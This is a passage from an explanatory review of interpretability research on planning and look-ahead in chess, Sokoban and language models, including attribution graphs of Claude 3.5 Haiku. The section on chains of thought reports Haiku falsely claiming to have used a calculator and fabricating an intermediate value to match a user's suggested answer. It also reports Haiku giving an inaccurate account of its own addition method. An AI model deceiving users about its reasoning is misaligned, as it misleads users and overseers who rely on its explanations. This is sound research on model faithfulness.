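The patching and blocking experiments show that the third move's target matters, but not that the activations identify it as the target. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. It takes the activations $h_{t_1}$ on the first move's target and compares them with the activations $h_y$ on every square $y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1}) + c$$

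The probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ during training, and it predicts the square with the highest score. Its formula resembles the one an attention head uses to weight the squares it draws from, because the probe's design is based on L12H12.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it predicted the square where the third move's piece lands with 92% accuracy. This figure covers only the landing square, although the abstract describes the result as predicting "the optimal move 2 turns ahead". A second probe predicts which square the piece comes from.

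Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares. A little can therefore be predicted from the board alone, but most of the accuracy of the probe on the trained network depends on what that network learned. The setup also makes the third move easier to predict, because the network solves all the puzzles, the replies are close to forced, and the probe receives the first move's target as an input. In a quiet position with several reasonable continuations, there would be no single third move to predict.

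### Longer lines

The third move is only one turn ahead for the solver. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests on the same network for the fifth and seventh moves, using 2,200 seven-move puzzles for the longest lines. The effects vary greatly with the kind of line. Patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect when the opponent has twice replied on the square the solver just moved to and the solver's fifth move goes elsewhere. The effect is slight when the fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved, as in a recapture.

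The abstract's claim that the network processes positions "up to seven moves ahead" calls for caution. The seventh move is the solver's fourth, counting the current one. Patching its target square has only a small effect, and in the set of puzzles Cruz examined most closely, the probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

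Cruz's more interesting finding is that some parts of the network are reused. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's target to the first, and it responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur early or late in the line. If the network had memorised each combination separately, there would be no particular reason for one head to serve several stages. There are exceptions, including a set of five-move puzzles in which the head did not behave as predicted. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be sharply distinct, since a pattern that covers enough pieces, squares and stages would function much like an algorithm.

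### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Keeping only solved puzzles also meant that the line the researchers looked for always pointed to the move the network played, so they could not have seen cases where look-ahead pointed to one move and the network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the same network.

A logit lens shows which answer a network would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. For the chess network, the method sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeps the rescaling steps between layers, and feeds the result into the part that scores moves. In a tournament between these versions of the network, the one that stopped after layer 10 earned a rating of 1082, the one that stopped after the second-to-last layer earned 1670, and the full network earned 2268.

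The later layers play much better overall, but they lose the correct answer to some puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten." They applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to find the solver's later moves when given the correct first move.

In the forgotten puzzles, which an intermediate layer solves but the full network gets wrong, the intermediate layer may sometimes be right by luck. Early layers tend to favour captures and middle layers tend to favour checks, and 77.9% of the right moves in these puzzles are captures and 76.9% are checks. But in 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the final layer's attention step. Only the last MLP comes after that step, which suggests that much of the reversal happens there.

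The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target again had an unusually large effect, and zeroing the same entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on their solved set. In one mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing the entry cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore raising the right move's probability, but the network gave another move a higher probability whether or not the entry was zeroed.

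Finding an algorithm in a network therefore does not establish that the algorithm decides the output. An intervention can show that a component changes the probability of a move, but other influences may add to the same score, and the network chooses the move with the highest total. To show that look-ahead decided a particular choice, an investigator has to show that the choice changes without it. Sandmann and colleagues ran this test on the forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the single entry displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them.

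Sandmann and colleagues attribute the reversals to general, learned preferences for safe play, which usually help but are wrong in these positions. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure these preferences, they calculated how each layer's favoured moves would change terms from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. Late layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

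They tested this explanation by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the network's activations. The direction they added at layer 13 made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Random directions did much worse.

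The steering result supports the idea that safety and tactics conflict, but it doesn't establish that this conflict caused the reversals. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than restore earlier solutions. Since so many puzzles reward sacrifices, a push towards aggressive play would improve the score even if something else had blocked the right move. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't have a precise account of how the network implements the safety priors.

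They did rule out one other explanation, that training had taught the network the wrong move. In these puzzles, the search that Leela uses in training picks the right move over the network's choice, so training would have taught the right move. The network's value output agreed with the search, rating the position after the right move above the position after the chosen one in 97.0% of cases. The network could recognise the better position when given it as input, but its first pass still led to the wrong move.

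A newer Leela network can fail in a similar way even when no look-ahead beyond the next move is needed. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position where White can give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Suppressing an internal feature that registers White's own pawn on g2 raised the mating move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalues defence. But suppressing a later feature that they place in this causal chain raised the mating move by only 3.62%, which leaves much of the path from the pawn to the decision unexplained.

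### Representing a future move and searching over alternatives

Look-ahead can follow a single line of play, while search evaluates several and compares them to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues tested only the line that the network went on to play, which they list as a limitation.

Cruz examined whether the network also looks ahead along a second line of play. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met the selection conditions. The network had to assign a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, and at least 70% to one continuation at each of the next two steps. The important squares had to be distinct, and the best line could not end in checkmate. The reported patching results cover four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other.

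Cruz concludes that the network considers alternative sequences. The result supports the claim that the network represents two continuations at once, but does not show that it compares them before the output. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the others more likely. Suppose two moves have equal scores and share all the probability. If patching lowers the second move's score by 1, the first move's probability rises from 50% to 73%, even though its own score has not changed.

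Lin and colleagues found signs of this kind of separation in the newer network. They broke its attention and MLP layers down into features, then picked the 100 features that most influenced the probability of each of the two most likely moves. On average, the shared features made up 7.05% of all features in either set, or about 13 of each move's 100. This overlap was 1.63% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions, suppressing a feature affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move. The network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel and compare them mainly through their final scores.

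Evaluating a few moves side by side and choosing the best could reasonably be called search. But AlphaZero's tree search also uses the results from one line to decide which line to examine next. None of these experiments tested whether a bad result on one line causes the Leela network to examine another within a forward pass.

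## Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle that provides a simpler setting than chess for studying whether a network abandons a bad line of play for a better one. The player moves around a grid of walls and floor and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in the mouth of a corridor may block access to everything beyond it. Play continues after such a mistake, but the level can no longer be solved.

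These irreversible pushes make Sokoban a test of planning, because a player has to see the trap before the push that causes it. Most studies use levels with four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area. A program generates the layouts, and researchers test networks on levels that were not in the training set, so memorised solutions don't help.

### A network with no built-in search

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The training is model-free, meaning that the designers gave the network no search procedure and no component for predicting the next position.

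Each layer of the DRC keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so a person can view it as a picture of the level. The network updates each square by applying a kernel, a small grid of weights that covers the square and its neighbours, and it uses the same kernel for every square.

The network is also recurrent, which means that it carries its activations from one move to the next. The standard version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is a tick. If $s_{t-1}$ is the network's state after the last move, $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board and $f$ is one run through the layers, the new state is

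$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

This gives nine layers of sequential computation per move, and unfinished work can continue during the next move.

The trained network solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set. It did only 3.5% worse with seven boxes than with the usual four. Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They count generalising well, learning from little data and making use of extra time as marks of planning, regardless of how the network works internally. But as with strong play in chess, learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

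### Probes for a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a DRC they had trained. They guessed that the network would store it as a map rather than a list of moves. For each square, they defined two variables: the side from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each variable has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

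Their linear probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Since most squares have the value "never", a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, for example) with recall $R$ (the share of true "up" squares that it finds):

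$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For upward pushes, the probe on the second layer had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.920, for an F1 of 0.913. Its average F1 over the five values was 0.93 for box pushes, compared with 0.25 for a baseline probe given only the contents of the square. For the player's steps, the average was 0.86, compared with 0.23 for the baseline.

The baseline is weak because the contents of a single square reveal almost nothing about the route a box will take. Bush and colleagues also gave both probes a 3×3 patch, which raised the baseline's score for box pushes to 0.52 but raised the score of the probe on the network's activations only to 0.95. The network evidently stores most of what it has computed about a square at that square.

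They also tested the rival hypothesis that the network keeps an ordered list of moves. Probes trained on a whole layer to predict the player's move one to ten steps later did only a little better than probes trained on the raw board. The network therefore does not seem to keep such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

### The plan forming over ticks

Bush and colleagues drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board to see how the plan changed from tick to tick. The arrows usually formed connected routes between boxes and targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. The researchers therefore liken the process to parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points, and each side has to cover only part of the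 distance. A kernel updates the whole board at once, unlike standard search programs, which extend one position at a time.

The network also revised its routes. In one level, the arrows first showed a box taking the shortest route down a corridor, which would have blocked the player's way to another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route. In other levels, two routes led to the same target at first, then one switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

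The researchers built the levels in these examples by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels. Two measurements support them. In the first, the player had to stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels. The probes' F1 scores rose during those 15 extra ticks, so the plan was coming closer to what the player later did. The second used levels where an obvious first push would block a corridor and trap the player outside. The network solved at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2 without idle steps, but needed two idle steps to solve half at length 10 and three at length 14. A plan that grows back from the far end of the corridor would also take longer to form in longer corridors.

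### Editing the plan

To test whether the plan produces the player's moves, Bush and colleagues changed it. A probe learns a vector $w_k$ for each value $k$, such as "right" or "never". Adding this vector to the activations $g$ at a square should make the network represent that value there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which one box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and one arrow vector at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

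| Layer edited | Player's path, probe vectors | Player's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases, and their results varied greatly between vectors. Some may have worked simply by disrupting the short route, leaving only the long one. The probe vectors still did much better, and the arrows decoded after an edit usually traced the new route, which suggests that the edit changed the plan and not just the next move.

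Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the network. The network failed all of another 200 corridor levels when it had to move immediately, because it pushed a box into the entrance, but it solved most of them after some idle steps. The researchers inserted a single arrow at the entrance, meaning that the player would later step into the corridor. The plan would normally reach this conclusion by growing back from the far end. With the arrow in place, the network could solve levels it had failed, without the idle steps. This is close to the ideal test of an intermediate step, because the researchers supplied the result of the missing computation and the rest of the solution followed from it.

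### Long plans and pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own 1.29-million-parameter DRC and tested its plans on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This range is less surprising for a map than for a list of moves, because an arrow near a target can stay correct from when the route is complete until the box arrives.

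Their edits worked less often than those on handmade levels. When the researchers changed the planned direction of a box at its current square, the box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failures were edits that would have trapped the box. The rate was 82.5% under a more lenient measure, in which they tried all three alternative directions and only one had to work without an obvious trap. The plan therefore guides the moves, but when the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

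Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the player sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box. Each step gives the network three more ticks of computation but lowers the score by 0.1 points. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so, ignoring the smaller rewards for placing boxes, a two-step detour raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a solution by more than two percentage points.

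The researchers call this pacing and found 13,702 cycles of it in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. If pacing gives the network time to plan, the plan should be poor when a cycle begins and improve quickly during it. On the hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

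Those figures are correlations, so the researchers also intervened. Forcing the network to stand idle for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle that was about to begin with the same number of idle steps, the player then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these networks did so instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Some cycles may still be accidents, but the experiments are good evidence that training rewarded the extra computation.

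### Reading the plan channel by channel

A probe can combine many numbers, including some that only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that probes were largely unnecessary. They examined all 96 of the network's channels, 32 in each of three layers, and labelled most of them by hand. In 20 channels, a high value at a square means that the player will push a box from there in that channel's direction. Another ten do the same for the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the remaining channels, some mark the positions of objects or select the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

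To test the labels, they erased the values the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

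They also edited the channels directly to make the player choose a different move. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, only slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the channels that track the player succeeded in 53.2% of cases, up from 20.7% with the probe. The main advantage is that a person can read the plan from a channel without training a probe.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the period after that. This lets the network handle two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

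### How a path grows and how a bad branch disappears

Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the kernels that connect them. Suppose a box stands on square 2 of an empty row and a target on square 7. The correct plan has a "push right" arrow on squares 2 to 6. In simplified terms, one set of kernels recognises the box and the target and places an arrow at each end of this path. Plan extension kernels then fill in the squares between, with the forward kernel copying an arrow one square to the right and the backward kernel copying it one square to the left.

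| | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting arrows | → | | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | | → | → | |
| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → | |

A path that grew from the box alone would need four extensions instead of two. Other kernels stop the arrows from spreading too far by placing negative values at the target and behind the box. Walls stop them in the same way. If the route has to turn, a turn kernel uses an arrow in one channel, such as "right", to start a new one in another, such as "down". The turn kernels have smaller weights, so a path normally continues straight for as long as it can.

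When a box has two equally good routes, the network may start to build both. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a route that is slightly stronger soon eliminates the other. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes were about equally strong at first, but one eliminated the other within two steps. After the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

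A related process removes dead ends. On a 20×20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. The straight branch was stronger and suppressed the other. The straight branch later turned a corner and ran into a wall, where the activation became strongly negative. Extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value spread back from the wall to the junction, weakening the branch. The suppressed branch then grew and joined the path coming from the box.

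Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by making the negative values at the wall positive. The bad branch remained, and the network's plan led through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to cases they did not filter out, where negative values in the short-term channels serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions.

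This account also predicts that the network will sometimes choose a longer route, since it would keep whichever route connects first. The researchers set the network's starting state so that a 13-step and a 7-step route each had two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. Its usual preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how quickly they connect, even though training penalised every step.

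That result helps with a disagreement over whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find predicted values for plans in the network's activations, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later experiments show competing routes, and a failure on one causes the network to develop another. But the network does not appear to compare the lengths of finished routes. Its process is more like a search that stops at the first workable solution than like AlphaZero's search, which compares average values.

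### Why so much is known, and how far it carries

Few studies of neural networks explain this much. A person can read the plan, check every push in it against the rules of the game, and edit it to see whether the player's moves change. The experiments on look-ahead in chess recovered one or two future moves and some of the parts of the network that carry them, while here researchers can also use the weights to explain how a plan grows. The weights are the same on every level, so this explanation is not specific to one input, whereas many explanations of language models hold only for the prompt that the researchers examined. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more networks from different random starts, and these developed similar channels and extension kernels.

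The account helped the researchers repair a failure. The network could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15×15 but no larger, however long it stood still. On large boards, the arrows faded as a path grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25, but larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop. The researchers describe their understanding as partial. They cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the route.

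Much of this success depends on features that large models lack. The DRC has a place for every square of the board, so investigators knew where to look for each part of the plan, and its 96 channels are few enough to inspect by eye. Its kernels reach only neighbouring squares, which almost forces a route to grow square by square, whereas attention in a transformer can connect distant positions in one step. Language models that loop their layers share the DRC's repeated computation, but the text they process has no board or fixed set of four moves to use as labels. Bush and colleagues had to guess the right labels before they could train a probe, and guessing them is much harder for a question about law or medicine.

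The results may not fully carry over even to other networks that play Sokoban. The 2024 study also examined a ResNet, a network that keeps no memory between moves, and again found a plan that influenced the moves, but the study's other main findings did not hold for this network.

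## How Claude 3.5 Haiku answers without written steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". A person would reach this answer by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Haiku writes nothing about Texas, so it either combined the two facts during the forward pass or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

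A language model may use almost any concept as an intermediate step, so researchers cannot choose probe labels in advance as they did for the Sokoban network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead broke Haiku's activations into millions of components, called features, and worked out what the active ones meant. They also drew attribution graphs, each showing which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt.

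### Building an attribution graph

The units inside an MLP, called neurons, make poor building blocks for such a map because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, replaces the MLPs with a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are the features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

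$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the substitute's estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training sets the matrices $W$, rewarding estimates close to the real outputs and penalising having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

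The substitute's normalised reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%, where zero would be an exact copy. In an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted easily.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the substitute. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add error nodes, which supply the part of the MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may use a different mechanism.

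The graph links the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The weight of a link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

or the source's activation times the strength of the connection. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 0.6 from features for Texas, 0.5 from features for naming a capital and −0.1 from everything else, for a total input of 1.0.

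Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. A pruning algorithm removes nodes and links that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. They give most weight to changes in the output, because their procedure guarantees some of the changes among the features.

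### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

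The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

This test is slightly weaker than the earlier triangle test, where copying the hypotenuse and copying the final answer would lead to different totals. "Sacramento" is both the capital of California and the answer to the Oakland prompt, so the output alone does not rule out that the transferred features already contained the answer. That is less likely because the Oakland graph has a separate group of features for saying "Sacramento".

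The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas. Haiku therefore seems to have used two-step reasoning and a memorised association at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these on almost every prompt they examined, so a correct account of one route may still leave out part of what caused the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, which is not how schools teach addition. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums that end in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

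Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature because it acts like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path failed but the approximate path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. This pattern did not hold when they suppressed the final 9. Haiku answered 91, but adding 6 to 6 would have given a number ending in 2.

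The same lookup-table feature is active in text without a plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995 by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because the feature had the expected effect in a setting unlike the sums the researchers used to interpret it.

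When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, in which it would add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Their explanation is that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add.

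Barez and colleagues count this as a latent shortcut, which they classify as a failure of completeness. Haiku's description is partly true, since the last-digit path does combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5, but the graph shows no carried 1. Because Haiku wrote the explanation after the answer, the example is evidence that a model's later account of its method can be wrong, but not evidence about whether steps written before an answer contribute to it.

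### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Instead, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed both and strengthened one for "green". Doing this at the line break changed the final word, but doing it at any other position had no effect.

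The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" several words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". This resembles the look-ahead in the chess network, but here the researchers could choose a new final word and see the model write a line that ended with it.

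For a random sample of 25 poems, researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. In the printed samples, the new lines no longer rhyme with the old ones, so the inserted feature overrode the rhyme that normally determines the candidate words. One line from the "rabbit" experiment ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

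Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or Haiku may sometimes improvise, and the graphs do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Working backwards from a planted answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined chains of thought that Haiku wrote before answering. For an easy problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, as it had written. A harder problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku cannot calculate directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, but the researchers caution that their method might have missed one.

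In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem called for multiplying the cosine by 5. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5:

$$\frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The cosine of 23423 radians is really about 0.755. Haiku had worked out which intermediate value would lead to the suggested answer and presented that value as the result of a calculation.

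Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the number the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, Haiku still found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

Changing the suggestion requires no access to the model's internals, and experiments on reasoning models use similar hints to test whether a chain of thought mentions them. Haiku's text shows a cosine followed by a multiplication, and only the graph identifies the division that produced the cosine.

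The graph does not explain why Haiku used the user's number at all, because that depended on its attention patterns. The test was also easier than a real audit would be, because the researchers wrote the prompt themselves and had a clear guess about what they would find.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The examples show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme or reasons in two steps, but not how often.

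Attention is one of the main gaps in these graphs. Each graph takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, for which Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces the letter B to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it omits all of the reasoning by which the model recognised 1945 as correct.

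Error nodes are another gap. They contribute to later features but have no incoming links, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. Haiku refused a misspelled request for a program to search for passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

Features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so they group features by hand, which takes time and leaves room for error. Even with addition problems, where they could check a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, they at first thought a feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5.

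The substitute model may respond to interventions differently from the original. In tests, a small change affected both models similarly one layer later, but the two models' responses diverged quickly over further layers. The researchers also usually changed several features together and chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Their experiments therefore support the broad route from Dallas through Texas to Austin much better than they support any individual link.

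### Earlier work on two-hop questions

Researchers call the Dallas prompt a two-hop question. Texas is its bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts. According to Pan and colleagues' survey, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to use it for the second hop.

Biran and colleagues (2024) suggested that many failures occur because the model identifies the bridge entity too late. In the models they studied, early layers identified this entity and later layers used it to complete the answer. If Texas appears only after the layers that can look up its capital, the model cannot use it. As Pan and colleagues describe, Biran and colleagues corrected some of these errors by copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and running the remaining layers again. Writing "Texas" as a token would help in much the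 same way.

Other researchers questioned whether correct answers came from two-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues later found that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when they excluded questions that a model could answer from a direct association between the first and last entities. In 2024, Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided such associations by training models on invented facts. Their models could combine two facts that appeared together, but they had to write a chain of thought to combine facts learned from separate documents.

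These findings make the traced Dallas example more informative than a correct answer alone, because the graph separates the route through Texas from the direct association. They also limit what the example proves, since Dallas, Texas and Austin often occur together in ordinary text, and Haiku might do worse with facts that appear together less often.

### Unspoken words in the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used a different method to look for intermediate steps in three later Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, translates an activation into the words it tends to make the model write, immediately or later in the text.

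A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the effect of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the final layer at the same and later positions $t'$. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

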